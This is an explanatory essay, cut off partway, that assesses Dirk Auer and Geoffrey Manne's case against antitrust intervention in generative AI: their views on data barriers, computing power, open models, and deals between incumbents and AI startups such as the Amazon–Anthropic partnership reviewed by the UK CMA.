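# Dirk Auer's case against antitrust alarm over generative AI

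## Dirk Auer, his institute and the theories of harm he disputes

Dirk Auer is a competition law scholar and the director of competition policy at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre in Portland, Oregon. Since early 2024 he has argued, usually with ICLE's founder Geoffrey Manne, that competition authorities have too little evidence for their fear that a few large technology firms will dominate generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request. He also thinks that acting on this fear too soon could protect today's leading AI firms from the rivals best able to challenge them.

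Much of the dispute is about theories of harm, which are accounts of how a firm's conduct, or a deal between firms, would damage competition. An authority must support its theory with evidence. When Google bought Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, the European Commission reasoned that adding Fitbit's data to what Google already held would hurt competition in online advertising. It cleared the purchase on condition that Google kept the data out of its advertising business, as Manne and Auer recount in *From Data Myths to Data Reality*. The authorities worry mostly about incumbents, which are large technology firms established before generative AI. Google, for instance, led internet search long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The products concerned include foundation models, such as the GPT models that ChatGPT runs on. Developers can adapt these large AI models, which are trained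 on broad data, to many uses.

Auer took his first law degree at the Catholic University of Louvain in 2010 and master's degrees at Liège and Chicago, then wrote a doctorate at Liège on the "innovation defence" in European and American antitrust law. In it he argued that enforcers should take care that their interventions do not weaken firms' incentives to innovate, according to LCII's *AUER Dirk*, a page of the Liège institute where he was then a research fellow. He joined ICLE in October 2018, finished the doctorate in 2019 and moved up to his present post in January 2022. He is also a guest professor at the University of Liège, where he teaches European competition law, according to ICLE's *Dirk Auer*.

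When ICLE (2022) announced his promotion, Auer said that some American lawmakers and enforcers seemed to be turning away from the consumer welfare standard, which judges conduct by its effect on consumers through price, quality, output and innovation. Under this standard, a chain of shops that drives smaller shops out of business by cutting its prices has done nothing wrong unless customers end up worse off. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at the time, had become known for a paper criticizing the standard. *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017) argued that it misses much of the power a firm like Amazon holds.

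### "Antitrust Dystopia and Antitrust Nostalgia"

Auer's later writing on AI uses a framework from *Antitrust Dystopia and Antitrust Nostalgia*, a law review article he and Manne published in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. They argue that scholars and officials who want tougher action against technology firms have two biases. Antitrust dystopia is the tendency to claim that new business conduct will turn a technological advance into an unprecedented threat to competition. Antitrust nostalgia is the assumption that abandoning a practice that seemed to serve competition in the past must do damage. Manne and Auer attribute both to a reflex that the economist Ronald Coase described in 1972. Coase said that economists look for a monopoly explanation when they don't understand a business practice, and that they find monopoly often because they understand few practices in this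 field.

On this account, the two biases lead to a precautionary principle for antitrust, which gives possible harms far more weight than possible gains when weighing costs and benefits. Manne and Auer borrow the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the odds and stakes are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. They see no reason to give up ordinary cost-benefit analysis where there is only risk. In their view, precaution becomes arguable when uncertainty might hide a rare catastrophe, and they find no evidence that this is true of digital markets.

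Manne and Auer's best example of precaution is a proposal to shift the burden of proof. In a 2019 report for the European Commission, Jacques Crémer, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and Heike Schweitzer considered highly concentrated markets with strong network effects, where a service becomes more valuable as more people use it. They suggested that in such markets an authority might lean towards forbidding suspect conduct and leave the incumbent to show that the conduct helps competition. Manne and Auer reply that network effects also benefit users, who gain from using the same service, so breaking up a market may harm them more than leaving it concentrated.

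The reply is partly fair, but "dystopia" poorly describes what the three wrote. They wanted to shift the burden because they thought markets of this kind do not easily correct themselves, which makes wrongly tolerating a monopoly a more lasting mistake than usual. One can believe that without dreading the future. To answer it, Manne and Auer have to show that dominance in digital markets does erode. The rest of their article tries to do so by arguing that data is plain information that many firms can use at once, and by using the history of Microsoft.

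In the 1990s Microsoft's critics feared that it would use its hold on Windows to take over the markets growing up around it, such as those for browsers and media players. The American court that heard the government's case found that applications created a barrier to entry, meaning an obstacle that keeps new firms out even when they could serve customers as well as existing firms do. Developers wrote programs for Windows because most people used it, and most people used it because it had the programs. Manne and Auer point out that the worst fears never came true. In January 2009 about 94% of internet traffic still came from Windows computers, according to *Antitrust Dystopia and Antitrust Nostalgia* (2021), their Truth on the Market summary of the article. A little over ten years later the figure was about 31%, and Google's Android had 41%.

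They doubt that the court cases brought this about, because the remedies were weak. They add that if the cases did help, it must have been through deterrence, which would mean that the existing law works and needs no reform. They even suggest that the barrier partly helped later entrants, because Microsoft had to encourage people to become software developers, whereas later entrants could rely on developers who were already in the trade.

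This history only partly supports Manne and Auer. By their own figures, Windows kept nearly all of its market for more than a decade after the alarm of the mid-1990s, so any correction was slow. Google and Apple, which ended its dominance, have both since faced antitrust suits. The point about deterrence counts against new laws but in favour of bringing cases under existing ones. Manne and Auer do not call the Microsoft cases misguided, and they cite a study by Martin Watzinger and colleagues (2020) in their footnotes. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* examines the 1956 settlement that obliged the Bell telephone company to license its patents.

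They make the fairly modest recommendation that authorities keep the existing thresholds for intervention, which exclude cases that rest on speculation alone. They prefer ex post enforcement, which acts on conduct after the fact, to ex ante regulation, which binds certain firms in advance without proof of harm in the particular case. The American suit against Microsoft was ex post enforcement, while the European Union's Digital Markets Act regulates ex ante by forbidding designated platforms to rank their own services above those of rivals, whether or not a given ranking has hurt anyone. In a short explainer that draws on the article, ICLE (2021) asks why the law should ban a whole category of conduct if authorities cannot show its harm case by case.

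### ICLE and its funding

ICLE calls itself nonprofit and nonpartisan. Law360, a legal news service, has called it "a right-leaning think tank", in a passage that ICLE reprinted in *Geoff Manne on the Google Search Antitrust Case*. ICLE says on its *About Us* page that it relies on private support from affiliated institutions, "industry partners" and individuals, and that it takes no government grants and does no contract research. It also says that its scholars work on the issues they think most pressing, but the page does not list any donors.

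InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, found some of ICLE's donors in tax filings. Filings for 2021 showed $592,000 from the Charles Koch Institute, and those for 2022 showed $125,000 from the Sarah Scaife Foundation and $100,000 from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body to which Google belongs. The site gives ICLE's legal name as International Policy Network US. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025), which lists the groups that receive the most substantial contributions from the company's American policy team, includes an "International Policy Network (IPN)" but gives no amounts. A London think tank of the same name closed in 2011, so the entry very probably refers to ICLE.

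Criticism of these ties has come mainly from the Tech Transparency Project, part of the watchdog group Campaign for Accountability. Its *FTC Tech Hearings Stacked With Google-funded Speakers* (2018) criticized gaps in Manne's and ICLE's disclosure of Google's support. Manne had acknowledged the support in testimony to Congress and in some newspaper articles, but in only four of the ten papers he published between 2010 and 2016 on policy matters important to the company. ICLE had also sent comments to the FTC without mentioning Google's money. Auer joined ICLE the month after the report, so none of this concerns his own disclosures. The project's *Working the Refs* (2023) named Amazon, Facebook and Google as funders of ICLE. The author note in the 2021 article, which does concern Auer, describes the institute as nonprofit and nonpartisan, as Manne and Auer usually do, and mentions no funder.

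ICLE's general answer, given on its own page, is that it does no research to order. In 2017 the Campaign for Accountability published *From the Data*, a report that counted a paper by Manne and the law professor Joshua Wright among the academic work Google had funded. Google was more combative than ICLE. In *Responding to the "Campaign for Accountability" report on academic research*, it called the report "highly misleading", saying that it attributed to Google any work supported by a body that Google had ever joined or given money to. Google also said that it requires the people it funds to disclose the funding. Fortune (2017) noted that the Campaign for Accountability had an undisclosed backer of its own, the software company Oracle, which was then fighting Google in court over Android.

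Money of this kind can affect which questions an institute takes up and which studies its scholars cite, even if they believe everything they write. Jonathan Kanter, as head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, described an appeals court that relied on an economic study without knowing that the defendants had paid its author. In a milder case, Auer and Manne rely on the economist Catherine Tucker for the claim that data brings few advantages of scale. Tech Transparency Project's *Google-Funded Speakers Dominate Policy Conferences* counted three Google grants to Tucker, worth $155,000 in total, but concedes that nobody can know whether Google's money changed any researcher's position.

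Funding doesn't predict opinions very well either. The 2018 list of speakers with links to Google included Jason Furman, because the institute that employed him took Google's money. Furman later chaired the British review that warned of an "unmatchable advantage" for incumbents with data, a conclusion Manne and Auer have attacked. Funding is a good reason to check what ICLE's authors leave out, especially when they summarise literature that most readers will never read. But it doesn't affect whether Windows fell from 94% of traffic to 31%, or whether the fall supports the inference they draw from it.

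### The theories about AI

By early 2024 the authorities' worry had moved from search engines and social networks to AI. That February the Financial Times quoted Khan as saying that enforcers were "still reeling from the concentration that resulted from Web 2.0", the generation of online platforms that includes Google and Facebook, and did not want "to repeat the mis-steps of the past with AI". Critics say the missteps were overlooking the importance of data, letting mergers through and allowing early movers to entrench themselves. If a market tips towards one firm and stays that way, an authority that waits for full proof will act too late to do much. Manne and Auer (2024), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, called the authorities' reaction "deeply troubling". They wanted enforcers to ask first whether the rise of new AI firms had undermined their old assumptions.

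Several authorities invited comments. Auer's name is on these submissions:

- March 2024: European Commission, on competition in generative AI (with Manne)
- May 2024: UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), on partnerships between large technology firms and AI developers
- June 2024: Canada, on AI and competition
- July 2024: US Department of Justice, on competition in AI
- November 2024: Japan, on generative AI and competition

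He also signed a submission to the CMA in February 2025, by Manne, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), but its subject was Google's search business.

Four theories of harm recur in the debate, and Auer disputes all of them:

1. Data entrenches incumbents, because more users yield more data, which improves the product and attracts still more users (a loop known as data network effects).
2. Incumbents will practise leveraging, which means using a strong position in one market, such as search or cloud computing, to gain one in AI.
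3. Incumbents neutralise promising startups through partnerships, by investing in them or hiring away their staff before they can grow into rivals.
4. AI services form narrow relevant markets, that is, small sets of products that customers treat as substitutes, and within each a few firms hold power.

Officials often combine these theories. In comments to the US Copyright Office in October 2023, the FTC warned that incumbents control both computing power and large stores of training data, and may have an incentive to use that control unlawfully to entrench themselves in AI. Auer's first response, in a submission to the European Commission with Manne, is that OpenAI, Midjourney and Anthropic would not have grown as they did if incumbents could easily extend their dominance to AI. He was blunter in remarks to the news site Law.com, which ICLE reprinted in *Dirk Auer on AI Legal Services*. Google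 had just released Gemini, and he said it seemed "years behind" OpenAI's rival product. But he was judging Gemini in its first months, and the leader in a young market can change. Auer and Manne therefore also had to explain to the Commission why the incumbents' advantages should stay small, and most of their argument is about data, the advantage that enforcers cited most.

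## Data as a barrier to entry

Enforcers worry about data network effects, and Google Maps is a familiar example. Drivers' phones show how fast traffic is moving, which improves the app's predictions and so attracts more drivers. A newcomer with a better method might still predict traffic badly because it has too few drivers to learn from. The Institute for New Economic Thinking, in *Neural Network Effects*, applied the same reasoning to foundation models. It warned that the market for these models could tip towards one firm or a few, although it thought network effects were weaker there than in social media.

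### Google/Fitbit and Meta/Within

The European Commission reasoned similarly when it reviewed Google's purchase of Fitbit. In its December 2020 decision, it considered both the data on existing Fitbit users and the extra capacity to collect data that Google would gain. Google had to promise to keep Fitbit's data out of its advertising business, maintain other companies' access to Fitbit users' data, and ensure that rival makers' wearable devices would still work with Android phones.

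Data played a smaller part in the FTC's 2022 suit to stop Meta from buying Within, which made a fitness app for virtual-reality headsets. Meta makes the Quest headset and runs its app platform. The FTC alleged in its complaint that this gave Meta "unique access to VR user data" and that Meta used the data in strategic decisions. But the FTC's main argument was that Meta could have built a rival fitness app instead of buying one. A federal court refused to block the purchase in early 2023, and Meta completed it.

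Manne and Auer discuss both cases in *From Data Myths to Data Reality* and write that several enforcers have "prevented" large platforms from buying smaller firms because of fears about data. Both purchases went ahead, so neither case is an example. Their complaint that the authorities had little empirical evidence is stronger. They point out that the Furman review cited only two empirical studies in its section on incumbents' data, and that the two contradicted each other.

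The Justice Department accused Google of denying rival search engines the scale they need to learn from people's queries. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google and counted scale among the barriers that protect it. That finding concerns search, where the feedback loop between data and users is probably strongest, and it is limited evidence about chatbots.

### Can a better product be a barrier?

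Manne and Auer also object to the idea that data is a barrier to entry. Firms use data to improve their products or make them cheaper. If the data is a barrier, then so is any improvement or price cut that a newcomer would struggle to match. This comes close to saying that "competition itself is a cognizable barrier to entry". Firms would then have to hold back and give customers something worse so that more firms could survive.

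This argument works well against penalising Google for making better maps. It is weaker for mergers, where a firm gets data by buying the company that holds it rather than by winning customers. It also doesn't address the newcomer that would serve people better than the incumbent if it had the users. Whether such a firm can lose because of data is a question for economic theory, and Manne and Auer themselves cite the fullest treatment of it.

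In that work, Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model an incumbent and an entrant that compete on price over an endless series of periods. A product's value to customers is its basic quality, *s*, plus whatever the firm has added by learning, *f(N)*, where *N* is the number of periods in which the firm has already won the customers. Learning stops at a threshold, *N\**, after which more data adds nothing. Once both firms have reached their thresholds, the entrant wins if

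*s*(entrant) + *f*(*N\**, entrant) ≥ *s*(incumbent) + *f*(*N\**, incumbent).

Before that point, each firm is willing to sell below cost to get customers it can learn from. An entrant with a lot left to learn gains more from each new customer than an incumbent that has learned nearly everything, so it will accept bigger losses. In the basic model, the firm that creates the most value over time wins, even if it starts with less data. This result supports Manne and Auer, but the model assumes that firms pay no fixed costs to stay in business. Developers of foundation models have enormous fixed costs, so an entrant may run out of money before it catches up.

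The result also changes when customers find it hard to leave. Google Maps learns across users, because one driver's journey improves another's forecast. Google's Nest thermostat learns mainly within a household, so a family that switches brands has to train a new device. When a product learns in both ways, customers have reason to choose the firm they expect others to choose. They may all stay with the incumbent because each expects the rest to stay, even though they would be better off switching together. Data then keeps out a firm that could serve customers at least as well, which makes it a barrier to entry in the ordinary sense.

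Chatbots may be products of this kind, because conversations can help developers train later models and assistants now remember individual users. *The Memory Wars* (2025) treats this memory as a new source of lock-in, because the more an assistant knows about someone, the less appealing it is to start over with another. Hagiu and Wright are less worried about data loops in general. In *Data-enabled learning*, an article for the consultancy Oxera, they argue that most people don't see how other users' data improves a product, so they choose based on its current quality. They also note that a firm can buy data more easily than it can acquire customers.

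#### Forcing incumbents to share

Manne and Auer cite the same model against making incumbents share their data, a remedy that European policymakers favour. They write that the remedy "may sometimes dampen competition in generative AI markets". In the published version, *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2023) found that the effect of sharing depends on how far apart the firms are. If one is far ahead, sharing helps consumers because it turns the laggard into a serious competitor. If the two are close, sharing hurts consumers because each firm expects to receive the other's data anyway, and so has less reason to offer low prices to win customers of its own.

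Manne and Auer give both halves of this result in a footnote but only the discouraging half in their main text. The half found only in the footnote is more relevant, since authorities usually consider forced sharing when one firm is far ahead. The model is also general and not specific to generative AI. They use it more fairly on privacy law. Rules that slow learning from customers harm an entrant more than an incumbent, because the entrant still has most of its learning to do.

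### The argument of February 2024

*From Data Myths to Data Reality* appeared in the CPI Antitrust Chronicle in February 2024. Its central premise is that returns to data diminish. Past some point extra data adds little, so a firm needs enough data but not the most. Manne and Auer rely on the literature survey in their 2021 article and on a 2019 review by Catherine Tucker, who found "little evidence of economies of scale and scope in digital data". They also quote the economist Andres Lerner, who concluded in 2014 that the argument that user data entrenches incumbents rested on "unsupported assumptions". Manne and Auer repeated their doubts to the Justice Department in July 2024, in comments written with Kristian Stout, Lazar Radic and Mario Zuniga.

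The premise is plausible, but it doesn't get them all the way to their conclusion. Suppose that a chatbot's accuracy depends only on how many conversations its developer has learned from. The numbers here are invented:

| Conversations | Wrong answers per 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 |
| 10 million | 12 |
| 100 million | 9 |

Additional data brings sharply diminishing returns, since going from 1 million to 10 million conversations removes eight errors, while the next 90 million remove only three. Yet a newcomer with 10 million conversations still makes 12 errors to the leader's 9. If prices are equal and people notice the difference, they choose the leader, and the newcomer gets few of the conversations it needs to improve. It can break this cycle by charging less for a while or finding a better method. The gap would also disappear if conversations beyond the first 10 million brought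 no improvement. An authority needs to know at what point more conversations stop reducing errors, and whether a newcomer can collect that many.

In *Competing Bandits*, Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020) make a related criticism of studies that include one co-written by Tucker. They simulated two firms that learn only from their own users, with each user going to the firm with the better recent record. A small advantage in data grew into a large difference in market share. Studies that measure the returns to data at a single firm miss this effect because they leave out the users that a slightly worse product loses. However, the simulated firms compete on quality alone, so the entrant cannot offer the discounts that Hagiu and Wright's more optimistic result depends on. The firm with the better learning method also tended to win when enough users picked a firm at random.

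#### Public text and private feedback

Manne and Auer's next premise is that the most important datasets are not always proprietary. They say that OpenAI relies largely on public ones, such as GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. GSM8K is a weak example because it contains only about 8,500 problems and is public because OpenAI, which compiled it, chose to publish it.

The premise holds much better for the web pages and books from which a model first learns language, because a firm can collect a great deal of public text without owning a search engine or a social network. But only the firm that runs a chatbot has records of how people use it, including which answers they accept, what they correct, and when they give up and rephrase. The Mercatus Center observed in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* that many leading models learned from public data, but that larger models may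 need more specific data and more human feedback. Radsch (2026) goes further in *Layered Data Layered Power*, arguing that market power increasingly lies in controlling the flow of future data rather than in possessing datasets.

Manne and Auer support their case by citing Thibault Schrepel and Alex Pentland's view that the amount of data matters less every day. But in an introduction to the same paper for the Network Law Review, Schrepel and Pentland wrote that "foundation models are subject to positive feedback loops", since more users mean better training. Tucker (2024), in *How does competition policy need to change*, judged the traditional tools of competition policy largely robust but thought that access to unique data could influence markets.

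It is still uncertain how strong the loop is in practice. Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) found in *Contested Ground* that traditional data feedback loops are largely absent from generative AI. A long conversation is harder to turn into an automatic improvement than a click, which a search engine can count as a sign of success. They added that this could change as firms use more proprietary data to personalise their products. Three of the four researchers had advised technology firms, including Microsoft, on antitrust questions about AI, and the fourth later joined an advisory council at Anthropic.

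Hagiu and Wright have reached a similar view of ChatGPT. Their *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy* (2025) discusses the risk that data loops could tip the market for foundation models. A few months later, in *Could the GPT Store Turn ChatGPT into a Platform Powerhouse?* (2025), they judged that OpenAI probably can't rely on data network effects to become dominant. They saw more potential in a store for applications built on ChatGPT, where users and developers would attract each other, as on the iPhone. If they are right, Manne and Auer have the stronger argument about data, but this older kind of network effect could still entrench OpenAI.

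#### Curation, synthetic data and engineering

Manne and Auer also argue that skill can make up for having less data. A model trained on a few well-chosen photographs of basketballs may draw a better basketball than one trained on every photograph that includes one. Developers can also use synthetic data, which a computer generates, in place of records collected from people. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) summarises a similar argument by the legal scholars Michal Gal and Orla Lynskey, that synthetic data can enlarge datasets otherwise too small to be useful and so reduce an incumbent's first-mover advantage.

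Both techniques reduce the data a newcomer needs. But an incumbent can also generate synthetic data, and it has more data to curate. Asoni and colleagues add that models trained repeatedly on other models' output may accumulate errors. Engineering therefore helps a newcomer most when the newcomer is better at it than the incumbent, as OpenAI was in 2022.

### The chatbot market in 2023 and 2026

Manne and Auer's main evidence is OpenAI's success. When they wrote, ChatGPT held an estimated 60% of the market. In April 2023 it had 206.7 million unique visitors, compared with 19.5 million for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Midjourney, Dall-E and Stable Diffusion led in image generation, although Google and Meta had vast collections of pictures. Manne and Auer reasoned that if owning data reliably gave firms a large advantage, these startups would not be leading.

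The April comparison slightly favors ChatGPT, because Bard had opened to the public only in late March. The Similarweb post that is the source of both figures reported in its headline that Bard rose 187% in May while ChatGPT's growth flattened. More importantly, OpenAI's early lead shows only that a startup could do without the incumbents' data at the beginning. In 2022 no company had a large store of conversations with a capable chatbot, but a startup that enters now has to compete with companies that do.

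The same limit applies to an older example that Manne and Auer take from a 2015 post by Manne and Ben Sperry, which draws on Lerner. Uber, Lyft and Sidecar had no customer data when they challenged the taxi companies, and they competed successfully anyway. Sidecar was able to enter the market without that data, but it could not keep up with Uber's spending and closed at the end of 2015.

By late 2026 the chatbot market had a clear second and third firm. 林 (2026) reported in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* that, by Similarweb's figures, ChatGPT had 55.7% of web traffic to generative AI services in October. Gemini, Bard's successor, had 24.2%, up from 13.6% a year earlier, and Anthropic's Claude had 11.5%, up from 2.3%. These shares exclude mobile apps. In Sensor Tower's count of assistant apps at the end of May, ChatGPT had 46.4%, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, with every other company below 5%. Hale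 (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that ChatGPT had never before fallen below half.

The leading assistants all have huge numbers of users. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarises an interview with OpenAI's Adam Fry. Gemini's app passed a billion monthly users in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), though a monthly count is a looser measure because one visit in a month is enough. Meta's assistant is harder to rank because people mostly use it inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, and neither count of market share captures that use. Mark Zuckerberg put it at a billion monthly users as early as May 2025.

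#### What explains Google's recovery

Google, the firm with the most data, has more than recovered from a poor start in generative AI. This is weaker evidence against Manne and Auer than it may seem. Google already had its search logs, maps and videos in 2023, when Bard was far behind, so that data can't by itself explain why it caught up later, though Google may have learned to use it better.

Distribution is a more likely cause. Google builds Gemini into Search, Android, Chrome and its office software, so people come across it without looking for it, but this can't be the whole explanation either. Gemini's share on the web rose by more than ten points in a year, in a count that omits most of its use on Android phones. It then fell from about 27.8% in May to 24.2% in October, although Google still had the same channels. Claude's share grew fivefold over the year without a search engine,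 browser or phone operating system behind it. Model quality probably matters a great deal, and distribution helps Google most when its model is good enough to keep the people it reaches.

Claude's growth is the best new evidence for Manne and Auer's argument since 2024. A strong data loop should have made it very hard for a firm with about a fiftieth of the traffic to grow so fast. ChatGPT's long lead is more ambiguous. It may come from a good product and a famous name, or from the data in a billion people's conversations, and market shares don't show which.

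Manne and Auer also wrote in 2024 that there was "at least a case to be made" that the strongest competition for OpenAI would come from the incumbents, and they warned authorities against stifling it. Google is now OpenAI's largest rival by a wide margin, which supports their prediction. But the third-placed firm is a startup, so the prediction fits Google better than incumbents in general.

The claim that the incumbents' data is worth little is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the rest of Manne and Auer's argument. If it is true, the incumbents must owe their strength as challengers to something else, such as money, computing power or the ability to reach billions of people. Manne and Auer allow for this when they say that the incumbents' existing services could become an advantage once AI companies focus on making money and growing. But a newcomer may find those assets even harder to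 match than data. Anthropic, the most successful recent challenger, has taken investment from both Amazon and Google and rents computing power from them.

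## Computing power, open models and deals with AI startups

Even if data is a weak barrier to entry, a newcomer still needs machines to train and run its models. AI services depend on several layers of supply. When an office worker asks Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a report, the Copilot application can pass the request to a foundation model from OpenAI. The model runs in a data centre of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, which rents out computing power. The data centre needs specialised chips, many of them from Nvidia.

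Critics see computing power as a stronger barrier than data partly because two developers can't use the same chip at once, whereas they can train on the same web page. Better methods let a newcomer manage with fewer chips, but a rival with more chips can adopt those methods too. The newcomer may also have to rent computing power from its competitors because, as the FTC has noted, Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the largest clouds and also develop AI models.

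In 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computation, and the three largest cloud providers had 74% of the cloud market. These figures come from *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 brief by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The shares are three years old, but the five largest American technology firms have since spent heavily on infrastructure, with capital investments of $400 billion in 2025 and $660 billion forecast for 2026. That money pays for much more than training models. A startup can avoid most of the cost by renting machines, but it then depends on the firms that built the infrastructure.

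### Open models and new chips

In their July 2024 comments to the Justice Department, Manne, Auer and their co-authors wrote far more about data than about computing power. One of their two points relevant to computing power is that a startup can avoid the initial cost of training by building on an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that others can run and adapt them. They quote Susan Athey, who had just left her post as the department's chief antitrust economist, as saying that two or three open models of high enough quality might be enough to constrain the commercial ones. Manne and Auer saw no shortage of open models, since xAI, Meta and Google were all giving them away.

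The OECD partly agrees. It credits open-source development with lowering entry costs, putting pressure on incumbents' prices and reducing dependence on a few providers. But a free model still costs money to run. A startup that serves one to a million people needs many chips, and it will often rent them from the same cloud providers as everyone else. Open models therefore put much more pressure on OpenAI than on Nvidia or Amazon, which may even sell more as free models spread.

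The pressure that open models exert depends on how far they trail the best closed models. Someone who wants routine summaries can switch to a slightly older model, but a company that needs the strongest coding agent can't. If the gap is only a few months, a leader has little time to charge extra for being ahead. Companies can also decide to stop releasing open models. Two of the three that Manne and Auer named are incumbents, and neither has promised to publish its best models indefinitely.

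They also argue that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are designing their own chips to depend less on Nvidia. Anthropic, for example, agreed as part of its partnership with Amazon to train and run future models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips and to help develop later versions. This gives Amazon a demanding customer and makes it a more serious rival to Nvidia. But a startup that switches from Nvidia's chips to Amazon's then depends on Amazon instead, which also sells AI models. Competition in chips can therefore grow while the largest cloud companies extend their reach.

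### Competition among models

The OECD found plenty of competition among the models themselves. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47. Over three years, the number of developers with a model that no rival beat at its price grew from two to eight, including incumbents and newcomers, and a model usually kept that position for only a few months. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Customers' bills may have fallen less, because these prices are per token, a small piece of text, and AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do.

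These findings support Manne and Auer's view that leads in AI are hard to keep. But the OECD calls the structural risks elsewhere in the supply chain "real, persistent and expected to intensify". Eight strong developers can undercut one another while paying the same few suppliers of chips and cloud services. Customers would gain from lower prices, but the suppliers could keep much of the profit and decide which developer gets scarce machines first.

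The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, whom the OECD cites on these risks, accept in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) that the leading developers compete fiercely, but they doubt this will last. Training a model is a large fixed cost, while serving one more customer costs little by comparison, so the developer with the most customers can spread the training cost most thinly. If each generation costs more to train than the last, fewer companies will be able to pay, and one or two may come to dominate the market. They also worry about vertical integration, where one company owns several layers and can favour its own products.

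The OECD's figures show no sign of the market tipping so far, since the number of leading developers has quadrupled. The worry about vertical integration has more support, because OpenAI and Anthropic, the two most successful newcomers, both relied on incumbents for funding and computing hardware. The terms of those deals matter a great deal to Auer's case.

### The argument for the partnerships

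In April 2024 the CMA asked for comments on three deals. Manne, Auer and Zuniga replied two weeks later that none seemed to warrant an investigation under merger control, the power to review deals that give one firm control or influence over another.

| Deal | Terms reported at the time | CMA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | $4 billion invested in a company valued at $18.4 billion (about 22%) | Outside its powers, September 2024 |
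| Microsoft and Mistral | $16 million invested in a company valued at $2.1 billion (under 1%) | Outside its powers, May 2024 |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Staff hired, and $620 million paid for a licence | A merger, but harmless, September 2024 |

Manne and Auer's main premise is that Amazon and Microsoft gained no control over the startups. Amazon would reportedly get no seat on Anthropic's board and no special voting rights, and Microsoft's share of Mistral, a French developer, was tiny. Microsoft also hired two of the three founders of Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, and bought a non-exclusive right to sell its model. Manne and Auer say merger law did not cover the hiring. They add that nobody had reported an exclusivity clause in any of the deals, so other companies could keep using the startups' models.

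They also see no sign of a killer acquisition, in which a company buys a rival to shut it down. This is plainly right about Anthropic and Mistral, because Amazon and Microsoft wanted to sell the startups' models through their clouds. Manne and Auer go further in their July comments and say that no solid evidence supports the fear of killer acquisitions in AI markets generally. They rely on a paper by law professor Jonathan Barnett, but the passage they quote is about the drug industry.

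Manne and Auer argue that the partnerships should even increase competition. Incumbents have the money to take risks, so they may fund a startup faster than other investors would. They also have data centres ready and products through which a startup can reach customers. Manne and Auer infer from the startups' willingness to sign that incumbents offer something other investors don't. However, a startup would also sign if the incumbent were overpaying to keep a future rival close. Manne and Auer mention this possibility but set it aside, mainly because they have found no control or exclusivity in the deals.

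#### Protection against holdup

Manne and Auer argue that a partner's stake in an AI startup can reduce the risk of holdup. Holdup happens when one partner makes an investment that is worth much less outside the partnership, and the other then demands better terms. Suppose that Anthropic rewrites its software for Amazon's chips. Moving elsewhere would then be expensive, so Amazon could raise its prices. If Anthropic expects this, it may never do the work. A stake in Anthropic gives Amazon a reason to treat it fairly, because Amazon bears part of any harm it does to the company.

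The protection is only partial. If Amazon had a right to 22% of Anthropic's profits and extracted an extra $100 million from the company, it would lose about $22 million through its stake and still gain $78 million overall.

Manne and Auer cite a 1986 paper by the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, who treat ownership as the purchase of control over whatever a contract leaves open. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Amazon gained no control over Anthropic. If Amazon's stake prevents holdup in the way Grossman and Hart describe, it gives Amazon some say over Anthropic. Without that say, the stake protects Anthropic only by making Amazon share its losses, which is a weaker protection.

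### Influence without control

A supplier can influence a company without owning much of it. A startup that has committed most of its computing budget to one cloud provider may hesitate to launch a product the provider would dislike. The provider may also learn the startup's plans. Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, argues that a cloud company can learn even from ordinary billing how a competing lab uses its machines and where the lab's research is heading.

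British merger law covers some of these cases, because the CMA can review a deal that brings "material influence", the ability to affect a company's commercial policy without being able to decide it. Manne and Auer mostly argued that Amazon lacked control, which is harder to establish than material influence, so they left part of the legal question open.

According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), a contract for computing power or distribution can give the supplier material influence over a developer if it makes the developer dependent on the supplier. Mistral was not dependent on Microsoft because it got most of its computing power elsewhere and sold its models through several other platforms. Microsoft also had no board seat or veto. The CMA agreed with Manne and Auer in this case on both the result and the main reasons.

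MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* criticised the dependency test as so vague that it could make almost any large technology firm's investment in an AI developer suspect. The CMA said it looks for factors such as exclusivity and limits on how a developer may sell its technology, but it gave no threshold. Even a short inquiry may harm a startup that needs money quickly.

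#### Amazon and Anthropic

The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) confirmed much of what the press had reported. Amazon's investment could convert only into non-voting shares, and the agreements on computing power, distribution and licensing were not exclusive. But Amazon had secured the right to consult with Anthropic's managers and advise them on significant business issues. Manne and Auer, who relied on public information, did not mention this right. The CMA said such rights could contribute to material influence.

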